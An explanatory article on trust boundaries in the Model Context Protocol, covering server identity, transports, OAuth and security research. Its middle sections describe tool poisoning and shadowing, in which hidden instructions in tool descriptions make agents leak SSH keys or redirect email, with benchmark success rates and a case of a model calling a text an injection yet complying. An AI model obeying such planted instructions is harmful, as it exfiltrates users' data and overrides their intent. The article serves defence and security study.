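# Trust boundaries and server identity verification for Model Context Protocol tools

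## What is an MCP server, and what does an agent take on trust from it?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs and data. It lets a language-model assistant search a mailbox, query a database or read a file, and a developer can write such a function once and offer it to every application that follows the standard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The Japanese trade press article *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, from ITmedia, covers this history and the reason for the design. Before MCP, connecting n models to m services could take n × m separate connectors. With a shared protocol, each model and each service needs only one, so the total falls towards n + m.

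Use of MCP has grown quickly. The project's July 2026 release announcement put downloads of its main software development kits (SDKs, the libraries programmers use to build MCP software) at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By late November Anthropic's figure was over 700 million, according to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* (2026). Some of these downloads come from automated builds, so the counts are a poor guide to how many people use MCP.

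Developers who wrote custom integration code knew which service it connected to, but an MCP application can connect to a server that nobody in the organisation has examined. The protocol defines the format of the messages but does not establish who runs the server, whether its functions are still the ones somebody approved, or whether its answers are right.

### Host, client, server and model

Suppose a company gives its staff an office assistant, an application that runs on each employee's laptop and uses two MCP servers. The first, called the mail server here, can search and send the employee's mail. The company's mail provider runs it in its own data centres. The second is an invoice reader, a small package by an independent developer that the employee installed on the laptop. It extracts the supplier, the amount and the bank account from a PDF invoice.

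Google runs a close real-life counterpart to the mail server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* (2026) describes Google's dedicated remote MCP servers for Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other office applications. From 1 February 2027, Google will require AI agents to use either these servers or a command-line tool, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). Both options ask the user to confirm before an agent sends an email.

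In MCP, the assistant is the *host*, the AI application that runs the model and decides which servers it may use. For each server, the host creates a *client*, a component that exchanges messages only with that server. A *server* is a local or remote program that offers *tools* to a host, and a tool is a function that the model can request, such as `send_mail`. The model doesn't connect to servers itself. When it "calls a tool", it produces a structured text request, which the host routes to the right client.

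The host does most of the security work. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, a server receives only the context it needs, and no server should be able to see into another. The host's own code has to enforce these principles. Another principle in *Architecture* is that servers should be extremely easy to build. This helps adoption, but it also means a host can infer very little about an author's competence or intentions from the fact that a server exists.

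### One request, from tools/list to tools/call

To find out what the invoice reader offers, its client sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a list of *tool definitions*. The invoice reader's might contain this one:

```json
{
  "name": "read_invoice",
  "title": "Invoice reader",
  "description": "Extract supplier, amount and bank account from a PDF invoice.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
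    "properties": {
      "path": { "type": "string", "description": "Where the PDF is stored" }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "account": { "type": "string" }
    }
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

Some of this goes into the model's *context*, the text from which the model produces its next output, alongside the user's request and the host's own instructions. The name, the description and the input schema, including the description inside it ("Where the PDF is stored"), normally go in because the model needs them to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. The title is for display to the user. The annotation is a hint to the host that the tool changes nothing. The output schema lets the client check the form of a result,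 though a host may also give that schema to the model. Hosts differ because MCP does not dictate how an application manages its context, according to the Model Context Protocol architecture guide.

The server's author wrote these fields, and nothing in the exchange verifies that they match the tool's code. A tool that deletes files could carry `readOnlyHint`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so the host must decide which servers to trust. The description is harder to handle because prose in the context can steer the model. Tool poisoning attacks exploit this by putting instructions to the model in a tool definition.

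The host repeats the procedure with the mail server and merges the tools of both into one list for the model. The employee then asks the model to read the new invoice from the paper supplier and mail the amount to accounts. The model picks `read_invoice` and supplies a file path, which the client sends with the tool's name in a `tools/call` request. The invoice reader opens the PDF and returns a result, and the host adds the result to the conversation. The model now has the amount in its context and produces a second call, `send_mail`, with an address and a text. The specification recommends that the host show the employee what this call contains and ask for confirmation before it leaves the laptop, but a host that skips this step still conforms.

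The mail server then reports that the message went out and sets the `isError` field to false. If the assistant tells the employee "I have sent it", its only evidence is the server's own response.

A server can return the same result as both plain text and structured data. The project's August roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026), acknowledges that a server's developer cannot tell which the model will receive, because that depends on the client. The specification recommends that the text repeat the structured data but does not require this. A host could therefore validate an amount in the structured data and pass the model text that gives a different amount.

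A server can also supply text beyond definitions and results. When a client asks a server to describe itself, the reply may include an `instructions` field, which Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) defines as natural-language guidance for the model. Since 24 November 2026, a public beta has also let servers provide Claude with *skills*, which are best practices and step-by-step workflows for longer tasks. ITmedia notes that a skill changes when the server does and that the user installs nothing. This is convenient for developers, but it also means that new guidance can reach the model without any user action at which a check would naturally happen.

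A server may also add, change or remove tools, and it may show different tools to callers with different permissions. A client can subscribe to change notices, but according to the architecture guide, delivery is only best effort and clients should keep requesting the list. Each list specifies how long, in milliseconds, the client may treat its copy as fresh.

### Local and remote servers

The invoice reader is a local server. Its client launches it as a subprocess, a separate program on the same machine, and the two communicate over standard input and output, the streams an operating system gives every program. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that each message is one line of text in JSON-RPC, a common format for requests and replies. Because the client launches the server, connecting to a local server means running its author's code. Unless the host or the operating system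 restricts the process, it can usually open any file the employee can.

The mail server is remote. Its client sends each message to a single web address as an HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser makes when it submits a form. The client receives either one JSON object or a stream of events in return, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of the transports. A public service would normally use HTTPS, which encrypts the connection. A remote server typically serves many clients at once, while a local one typically serves a single client. MCP has an authorization framework for HTTP, but a local server should take its credentials from its environment, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* of the base protocol. In practice, the credential is often a secret key in the server's settings.

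These differences determine which checks are possible. A client can verify that it has reached the holder of a remote server's domain name, but it can't inspect the server's code, which the operator can replace at any time. A local server has no address to verify, but its code is on the laptop's disk, where the company can inspect it and compare it with an approved copy. "Local" describes only where the program runs. An invoice reader on the laptop can send every PDF it opens to a remote web service without any visible change in the MCP messages.

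### What the July 2026 revision changed

MCP names its versions by date. The current version is 2026-07-28, according to the Model Context Protocol versioning page. In November, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) set a target of 30 March 2027 for the next one.

Under the previous version, a client had to open with a handshake, sending an `initialize` message with its protocol version, capabilities and name. A remote server could reply with a session identifier, which the client then attached to every later request. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the May announcement of the release candidate, this identifier tied the client to the machine that had issued it, so an operator with several machines needed special routing and a shared store of sessions.

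The July revision removed the handshake and the session, so a client can now send `tools/call` as its first message. Each request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a field named `_meta`, and the server must reject a request that lacks either. A client may query the server first with `server/discover`, which every server must support. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* also records that servers can no longer send requests of their own. If the mail server needs the employee to choose between two recipients with the same surname, it answers the call with a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the call with the choice attached.

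Losing the handshake matters less for trust than losing the session, because the handshake never authenticated anybody. The names in it were self-reported, and so is the `serverInfo` field in which a server now gives its name and version. Without a session, a server must not infer anything from earlier requests, even on the same connection, and two consecutive requests may reach different machines behind one address. The identity of a remote server can therefore only mean the identity of its operator. A host that has approved a server also has to keep its own record of what it approved, because the protocol has no session to which the approval could belong.

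A server that needs to remember something between tool calls now passes an identifier for it through the model. For example, the mail server might return a draft number from one tool and expect it back as an argument to another. The number should identify the draft without granting access to it, and the tools page advises servers that authenticate their callers to check authorization on every call. Otherwise, anyone who learned the number could send the draft.

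The old and new exchanges will coexist for a while. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the client in the official TypeScript SDK still performs the 2025 handshake unless the developer turns on the new behaviour.

### Hashes, keys, certificates and tokens

Most of the checks on servers and tools use a few standard techniques, all older than MCP. One is hashing, in which a program computes a short, fixed-length value, called a *hash*, from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

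The owner of a pair of keys publishes one, the *public key*, and keeps the other, the *private key*, secret. The owner can use the private key to compute a *digital signature* on a file. Anyone with the public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. The signature does not show who the holder is or whether the file's contents are true.

TLS is the encryption layer of HTTPS. A *TLS certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain name. The signer is an organisation that browsers and operating systems already trust. When the assistant connects to the mail provider's address, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.

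An *OAuth access token* works in the other direction, by showing the mail server what the assistant may do. OAuth is a standard that lets a user allow one program to act on an account at another service without giving it the password. The user approves the request at an *authorization server*, which issues the token, a string that permits certain actions for a limited time. The client sends it with each request. The token gives the assistant no information about the mail server, and if the assistant sends an ordinary token to an impostor, the impostor may be able to use it.

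### Trust boundaries and five questions

A *trust boundary* is a point where data or control passes between parties that are not responsible for each other, so the receiver has to check what arrives. The office assistant has only two connections but more than two trust boundaries.

The most obvious trust boundary runs across the internet, between the laptop and the mail provider. Another lies between the provider and everyone who has ever written to the employee, because the provider's reply to a mail search includes text that strangers wrote. No network separates the invoice reader from the assistant, but there is still a boundary between the company and the developers of the invoice reader and any other packages it loads. Each PDF adds another party, either the supplier who made it or somebody posing as the supplier. The mail server and the invoice reader exchange no messages, yet text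 from both ends up in the same context, so a sentence in an invoice can influence a call to `send_mail`, and only the host can control that.

At each boundary the same five questions come up, and a check that answers one of them may be no help with the others.

| Question | For the mail server | For the invoice reader |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this? | Does the mail provider operate the server at this address? | Who published this package? |
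| Is this what was approved? | Do the tool definitions match the ones the company reviewed? | Are the code and the definitions the same as on the day of approval? |
| What may it do? | Which mailboxes does the token open, and does it permit sending? | Which files, programs and network addresses can the process reach? |
| Is this answer authentic? | Did the reply come from the provider's server, without alteration? | Did the output come from the approved program, without alteration? |
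| Is this answer true? | Did the message really go out? | Does the account in the output belong to the supplier? |

Suppose a fraudster copies the paper supplier's letterhead, puts a different bank account on the invoice and emails it to the employee. The mail provider's certificate is valid. The invoice reader is the version the company approved, it can open only one folder, and its output reaches the assistant intact. The account number in the output matches the one in the PDF. Someone has to compare that number with a source outside the exchange, such as the bank details the company already holds for the supplier, to discover that the account belongs to the fraudster.

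## Why is every server, API and tool treated as an untrusted boundary?

In the invoice fraud, both servers worked as their developers intended. A malicious server could do far more damage, even without valuable access of its own.

The model uses the servers' tool descriptions to decide what to call and how, so it tends to treat them as guidance. No marker in the context reliably separates a tool description from an instruction to the model. Because all the servers share one context, the invoice reader's description can also mention the mail server's tools. The servers also have their own permissions, such as the mail server's access to the mailbox and the invoice reader's access to the files on the laptop.

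The invoice reader's author can therefore get an email sent without holding the mail token. The assistant's client holds the token, and the author only has to steer the model that directs the client. This makes the assistant a *confused deputy*, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The mail server can't detect the trick, because the request is well-formed and comes from the usual client with a valid token.

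MCP tools are gaining more authority that could be misused. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools in public repositories. Tools that change outside systems, rather than only read from them, grew from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

A host that treats servers as untrusted doesn't let the safety of a user's mailbox, for example, depend on the honesty of whoever wrote an invoice-reading server. It can do this without assuming that the developer is malicious.

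### Tool poisoning and shadowing

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" on 1 April 2025 for planting instructions in a tool definition. The attack works well because the model reads the whole description, while many applications show the user only a short summary.

Invariant Labs, a company that builds security software for AI agents, ran two experiments in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the first, a malicious server offered a tool that adds two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read two files before each use, copy their contents into a spare argument, and hide this behind an explanation of arithmetic. One file held credentials for the user's other MCP servers, and the other held a private key for logging in to remote machines. Cursor's agent read the files and sent them. The editor showed the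 user a dialog to confirm the call, but even when expanded, the dialog left out part of the argument, so the user could not see the key.

The second experiment connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with another adding tool. This time the adding tool's description contained a false claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. The agent then sent every email there, even when the user had named a different recipient, and the substituted address appeared only in the arguments of the call. This is *shadowing*, in which one server's definitions change how the model uses another server's tools. Because the attack worked without the user running the adding tool, a log of the tools in use would have shown only the trusted one.

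In the office assistant, the invoice reader could work the same way as the adding tool. An employee might ask the assistant to mail an amount to the accounts department, and the model would fill in a stranger's address.

Under MCP's design principles, no server should be able to see into another, but shadowing doesn't require that access. The invoice reader never reads messages to or from the mail server. The invoice reader's author only needs to know that a tool named `send_mail` exists, and if the mail service is public, anyone can find that out by connecting to it.

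*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol doesn't enforce isolation between servers by default. The catalogue also lists subtler forms of the attack. A poisoned definition can make the model add a blind-copy address to each email, which is harder to spot than a changed recipient because the email still arrives where the employee expects it. The instructions can also come in a tool's results, or shift the agent's behaviour gradually over many interactions.

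Private data can also cross between servers through the shared context. *MCPHunt* (2026) tracked data in agents connected to several servers and found that 11.5% to 41.3% of it, depending on the model, moved in ways that broke the test's policy. Extra instructions in the prompt cut the rate to as low as 0.3%, but their effect varied by model.

### How often do models follow a poisoned definition?

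Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on a single application. To find out how widely it works, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built a benchmark from 45 live MCP servers and their 353 real tools. With the help of language models, they wrote poisoned definitions for each server and then checked by hand that one of the server's own tools could carry out the harmful action. In each test they put the poisoned definition into the model's context next to the real tools, gave the model an innocent request and recorded which tool call it proposed. They counted a success only if the model proposed doing the harm with a legitimate tool. Calling the poisoned tool itself counted as a failure, since a user would notice it more easily. (The paper gives 1,348 test cases in its text, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.)

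The benchmark's 20 "agents" are 16 models, four of which Wang and colleagues tested both with and without a reasoning mode. On average, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable at 72.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came in at 34.3%, and Qwen3-14b without reasoning was the least vulnerable at 5.1%. Attacks that altered an argument, such as the recipient of an email, worked more often (46.7%) than attacks that made the model call a different tool, plausibly because the model was still calling the tool the user wanted. Models hardly ever refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the attacker's instruction.

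The wording of a poisoned tool description strongly affects whether the attack works. When Wang and colleagues pasted attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for injection through tool results, into tool descriptions, the attacks almost never worked. The successful descriptions also specified when the model should act and gave a plausible reason, typically a security check.

A real attacker could keep rewriting a description until it worked. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) automates this for *implicit* poisoning, in which the model misuses a legitimate tool without ever calling the poisoned one. One language model writes five versions of the description, a second tries each version on a set of sample requests, and a third judges whether it looks malicious. For each request, a version gets one point if the model calls the attacker's target tool and half a point if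 it calls the poisoned tool. It loses half the maximum score if the judge flags it. The best version and the reasons for its score go back to the first model, for up to three rounds.

Li and colleagues ran this on the 548 MCPTox cases of that type, in 12 settings covering nine models. Success against GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 48.2% with the hand-written descriptions to 84.2% with the new ones, and against DeepSeek-V3 from 44.8% to 78.4%. Success against DeepSeek-R1 barely changed, from 66.0% to 66.7%. The new descriptions were also harder to detect. When Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard ran on o1-mini, it flagged 17.2% of the tools with hand-written descriptions but only 1.0% of those with optimised ones. The share flagged by a second detection method fell from 77.4% to 31.4%. Each figure comes from a single run.

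All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. For newer ones, the best evidence comes from Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, who tested 18 models on 22–24 July 2026. They ran each model through 12 *frameworks*, the libraries developers use to build agents, with 45 attack scenarios. The agent had access to an honest server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. They also ran a web server that stood in for the attacker's and logged what reached it. This let them record calls that the agent really made, which MCPTox did not do. Across everything they tested, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the models differed enormously:

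| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 129 of 530 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 of 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

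The attacks counted as successful varied in how much harm they did. The planted secret demonstrably reached the logging server in 255 of the 2,113 successes. In about half of the 2,113, the model called a tool on the malicious server, which only recorded the call, but a real attacker running that server would already have had the data.

These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones to measure how much models have improved, because the test set-up makes a big difference. The same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% here. Comparisons within one study are safer. In the July results, the newest Claude models do far better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Mistral Large 3 does twice as badly as its predecessor, at 43.7% against 21.6%. MCPTox reported that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The July results suggest that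 whether this happens depends on how the developer trained the model.

There are also reasons for some caution about the very low rates. Shaikh and Montaruli used published attack techniques, which the models may have seen in training, and they did not optimise the descriptions against each model as Li and colleagues did. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway, which is worrying. Even a rate of 0.4% could be enough for an attacker who publishes a free server and gets a few thousand installations, because each installation is another attempt.

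Some attacks don't depend on persuasive wording. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested a browser variant of MCP in which web pages offer tools to an agent. Newer models resisted some attacks made through tool descriptions, and several of these had a 0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 but still worked on GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. But attacks on weaknesses in the protocol worked 94% to 100% of the time on average across these three models, about as often as on older ones. A better model therefore helps against poisoned text, but the host still needs its own checks.

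### The API behind the server

Most servers are thin layers over another system, such as a database or cloud service. The mail server, for example, passes requests to the provider's mail system through an API, the interface one program offers to another. This adds another trust boundary, which isn't visible to the host. The API receives requests under the server's credentials, which often don't show whether a request came from the employee, a model's mistake or a stranger. If the server forwards arguments without checking them, it becomes a confused deputy itself.

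MCP leaves it entirely to developers to decide how a server communicates with the systems behind it. Akamai, a cloud and security company, used an automated, AI-supported tool to review this communication in about 300 official MCP servers, and published flaws in three of them.

The MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for data analysis, had a security layer that verified users and inspected each query. The layer did not inspect one argument, the database name, which the server put in front of the query it sent. An attacker could therefore enter a complete database command instead of a name, an attack called *SQL injection*. The layer also checked only the first part of a query. Apache released a fix in December 2025.

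Before version 2.0.0, the server for Apache Pinot, another database, had no login for HTTP connections, so anyone who could reach it over the network could use it. It checked only that a query began with the word `SELECT`, which restricted queries to reading data but let them read any table. The flaw scored 10.0 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. StarTree, which maintains the server, has since added a login option, but according to Akamai the weak query check is still in the code.

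Anyone who could connect to Alibaba's server for its database service could look up the structure of stored tables without logging in. Alibaba classed the report of this flaw as "not applicable" and did not change the code.

Akamai calls these three representative but does not say how many of the 300 servers had flaws. The review does show that a non-malicious server with correct tool definitions can still expose the database behind it, and a host would not have found the problem by checking those definitions.

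A second case is *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address it shouldn't. Suppose the invoice reader could also download an invoice from a link supplied by the model. It would request the link from inside the company's network, where it can reach internal systems that outsiders can't. If a sentence in a PDF caused the model to supply an internal address, the invoice reader would fetch that address instead.

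*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 October 2026 that five organisations had fixed this kind of flaw in their servers. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five flaws. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did not check a request's final address or restrict redirects, in which a web server sends a visitor to another address. A crafted argument could therefore steer its requests to internal systems. Google's fix adds lists of permitted and blocked address ranges and guards against *DNS rebinding*, in which a domain name points to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one a moment later.

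At JPMorgan, one tool on a documentation server checked web addresses against an approved list, but a second tool on the same server fetched any address. JPMorgan introduced the flaw when it adapted the code from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. The other fixes were at the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

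Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no code in common would make this mistake, and he regards the five fixes as confirmation. Much of the account comes from him, although a public security advisory supports the Google case. His results show that large, well-funded security teams let the flaw through, but not how common it is, because he was looking for it specifically.

### What a server can't trust about its clients

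Requests from clients are also untrusted when they reach a server. The server's operator doesn't know who wrote the client, and even a legitimate client may be passing on arguments from a model that somebody has manipulated.

Removing sessions in July 2026 made this more important. When the mail server asks the employee to choose between two recipients with the same surname, the client's repeated call may reach a machine that has no record of the first call. The provider could keep the unfinished email in a shared database. It could also avoid running that database by including everything the server needs in the request for a choice and having the client send that data back.

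When a server gives its notes to a client to hold and return, the client could alter them. If the notes contain an entry such as "user 4411, sending approved", a modified client could change the number to another user's or add the approval itself. The server therefore has to treat the returned notes like any other outside input.

The usual remedy is to attach a keyed hash, which only someone with a secret key can compute. The provider's machines share the key, so any of them can recompute the hash and reject notes that have changed. The notes should also name the user and the operation and carry an expiry time. Otherwise a client could present genuine notes from one employee's request as part of another's. A keyed hash doesn't prevent a client from sending the same valid notes twice, so the server also needs to record which actions, such as sending mail or paying an invoice, it has already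 completed. The hash also doesn't hide the notes' contents, so confidential notes need encryption.

Model Context Protocol's security policy states that the SDKs don't protect a client and a local server from each other over stdio. Such protection would add little, because a malicious server can already run any code once the client has started it, and a malicious client has full control of the server process.

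### The dispute over launching local servers

That policy relates to a public argument that began on 15 April 2026 with *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* by OX Security, a software security company. A host starts a local server with a command, such as a program name and its options, which usually comes from a configuration file. OX Security pointed out that the official SDKs run this command whatever it is. If the command deletes files instead of starting an MCP server, the SDK reports an error, but the files are still deleted.

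OX found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant that let users specify their own local server. Anything a user typed as the launch command ran on the machine hosting the application. OX blamed the SDKs for a "systemic" vulnerability that every product built on them inherits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* gives OX's estimate of the scale: over 200 open-source projects, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. OX also said it had run commands on six live company services.

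Anthropic called this expected behaviour. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* quotes Anthropic as telling OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio and to say that developers are responsible for securing their own code.

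Anthropic is right about the basic mechanism. A client has to launch a program to use a local server, as the security company Penligent also notes, and the SDK can't distinguish a good program from a bad one. If the company's administrator writes a fixed command into the configuration file, the SDK runs the command the administrator chose. The download figures greatly overstate the danger because they include every developer who uses a fixed command or only remote servers.

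Anthropic's argument about permission is weaker. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (bdtechtalks) describes an attack in which a code editor's AI agent adds a harmful launch command to the local configuration file. In the editor Windsurf, the command ran immediately, without a click from the developer, so nobody gave the permission that Anthropic's defence relies on. In GPT Researcher, a user of the application chose the command but had no right to run commands on the machine hosting it.

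The flaw lies in products that let an outsider influence the launch command, and OX found more than ten serious vulnerabilities by its own count. Whether the SDKs are also at fault depends on what they should allow by default. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists the changes OX wanted: launching servers only from a declared manifest, blocking high-risk programs, requiring developers to opt in explicitly before a command can contain variable parts, and having marketplaces demand signed manifests from verified developers. The opt-in looks easy to add and would have made the developers of a product like GPT Researcher consider the risk. Blocking programs would achieve less, because many local servers start through general-purpose launchers such as `npx`, which downloads and runs a package, so allowing `npx` allows almost anything to run.

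Even with all these changes, an employee could install an invoice reader that steals files. The employee would have approved it, its manifest would be in order, and it would run with the employee's privileges.

### Can a company simply trust a reputable vendor's server?

The company already lets its mail provider store every email it sends. The provider has a contract with the company and a reputation to lose, and it seems unlikely to hide instructions in a tool description to steal mail it already holds. Checking the mail server as carefully as a package from an unknown developer seems like wasted effort.

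Some software makers build on this view. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations about poisoned or changing tool definitions and missing validation, and the organisations rejected all five. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for AutoGen, its agent framework, describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet a server as they would any other outside API. The MCP SDK's maintainers said that the host's review of tool calls provides the protection. Each answer is reasonable for the maker of one component, but all of them leave the checking to somebody else, usually whoever runs the host.

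A vendor's good reputation does not guarantee that its server is safe. Google and JPMorgan had no bad intentions when they shipped servers that could be made to contact internal addresses, and Alibaba, a large and established vendor, chose not to fix the flaw Akamai reported. Even an honest mail provider vouches only for its own software, not for what strangers write in the emails it delivers. Reputation is still good evidence about a vendor's intentions, and a company should use it to decide which servers to examine most closely.

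The vendor's honesty also doesn't protect its server from the others in the context. In Invariant Labs' second experiment, the email tool was worth attacking because it was trusted. The more a company relies on the mail server, the more an attacker gains by shadowing it from the invoice reader. Familiarity may also make this easier. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned tools on older models such as GPT-4o, suggests that agents examine an instruction less closely when it comes from a familiar tool, such as a standard file reader, than from a new one.

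A vendor can also change its tools after the company has approved them, as can an intruder who gains control of them. Even a vendor's good reputation doesn't show that a server is really the vendor's, because the host identifies a server only by a web address or package name, which somebody else may have chosen to resemble the vendor's.

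## How can a client know which remote server it has reached?

A server reports its own name in the `serverInfo` field, so any developer could enter the mail provider's name there. The Model Context Protocol's discovery page says the field is for display, logging and debugging, and advises clients not to rely on it for security decisions. The core protocol has no field that proves who operates a server, so a client has to use two older systems, TLS certificates and OAuth.

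### What a TLS certificate proves

Before a certificate authority signs an ordinary TLS certificate, it checks that the applicant controls the domain name. It may ask the applicant to publish a random value on the domain's website or in its records in DNS, the public directory that maps domain names to machines. Automated services do this in seconds for free, without having to check what the domain is for.

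Suppose the mail server's address is `https://mcp.mailprovider.example`. A successful certificate check for that name rules out an impostor on the office network or anywhere else along the way. It doesn't show that the domain belongs to the mail provider, or that the provider is honest. The address came from a settings file, and if somebody put the wrong address there, the certificate check will still pass even though the assistant has reached the wrong server.

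Many servers provide no further evidence of their identity, because authorization is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that servers reached over HTTP follow its OAuth rules, but a server that requires no authorization still conforms to the specification.

### The authorization flow, step by step

If the mail server does use OAuth, the assistant sends its first request without a token. The server rejects it with HTTP status 401 and gives the location of its *protected resource metadata*, a small file in the format defined by the internet standard RFC 9728. The file lists the authorization servers that issue tokens for the mail server, here `https://auth.mailprovider.example`. If the response doesn't include the file's location, the client looks for the file at a fixed path on the server's domain.

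The server gives the client a list of places to get a token. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, explains that an agent therefore never has to guess where to get one, and nobody can trick it into using the wrong place. This protects the client from outsiders, but not from the server that supplies the list.

The list may include several authorization servers, and the client chooses one. It then fetches a second file, this time from that server, with the addresses of the login page and the token service. This file must also contain the server's own identifier, called its *issuer*. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer in the file to be identical to the one the client used to find the file. Without this rule, one authorization server could pose as another. For example, if a file from `attacker.example` lists `honest.example`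 as its issuer, the client must discard it.

Next, the authorization server must identify the application making the request. When the client and server have no prior relationship, the client usually uses a web address as its identifier, and the server fetches a description of the application from that address. With the other methods, the client holds an identifier, and sometimes a secret, specific to one authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the client to store these credentials under that server's issuer and never present them to another authorization server.

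Suppose an intruder edits the mail server's metadata so that it names a different authorization server. A client that ignores the rule might send the intruder the secret it uses with the provider. A client that follows the rule registers again with the new server or, if an administrator set up its credentials by hand, should show an error. A web-address identifier contains no secret to steal, but because it isn't tied to one authorization server, a switch to another causes no registration error that might alert somebody.

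The assistant now opens the login page in the employee's browser. The employee logs in and approves, and the authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with an *authorization code*, a short-lived string that the assistant exchanges for a token. Another program on the laptop might intercept the code, but PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes a stolen code useless. Before opening the login page, the assistant generates a random secret *v* and sends only its hash, SHA-256(*v*), with the login request. To exchange the code, the assistant has to reveal *v*, and the authorization server checks that its hash matches the one sent earlier. A thief with the code and the hash still can't work out *v*. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a client to refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list support for PKCE.

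The login request and the token request also carry a `resource` parameter, from RFC 8707, with the address of the MCP server the client is trying to reach. The authorization server can write this address into the token as its *audience*, and the mail server must reject any token meant for a different audience. For example, one company login service might issue tokens for both the mail server and a travel-booking server run by another firm. Without an audience check, the travel firm could present the token it received from the assistant to the mail server. The token would be valid and from the right authorization server, so if its permissions were broad enough, the mail server would open the mailbox. Dissanayaka regards this "audience confusion" as the most common exploit in production.

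The client has to send the parameter even if the authorization server ignores it. According to the security considerations, tokens are bound to an audience only when the authorization server supports this.

### Mix-up attacks and issuer validation

PKCE and the `resource` parameter don't stop a *mix-up attack*, in which a client sends one authorization server a code that came from another. Suppose the employee connects the assistant to a malicious server that has its own authorization server. The attack on the mailbox could then go like this:

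1. The assistant starts a login at the attacker's authorization server and records that it will exchange the code there.
2. The attacker's login page immediately redirects the browser to the mail provider's genuine login page, passing on the assistant's identifier and the hash of its PKCE secret.
3. The employee, who may already be logged in with the provider, approves.
4. The provider's authorization server sends a code to the assistant.
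5. The assistant is still in the middle of a login with the attacker, so it sends the attacker the code and the PKCE secret.
6. The attacker exchanges them at the provider for a token to the employee's mailbox.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that the other defences fail because the client itself gives the attacker the PKCE secret, and because the attacker can tamper with the request, including the `resource` parameter, before it reaches the provider.

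RFC 9207 remedies this by having the authorization server add its issuer to the response in an `iss` parameter. In step 4, the response would then identify the provider, while the assistant has recorded the attacker. Because the two don't match, the assistant must stop before it sends the code to anyone. The comparison is character by character, so even an extra slash at the end is a mismatch. After a mismatch, the client also must not display error messages from the response.

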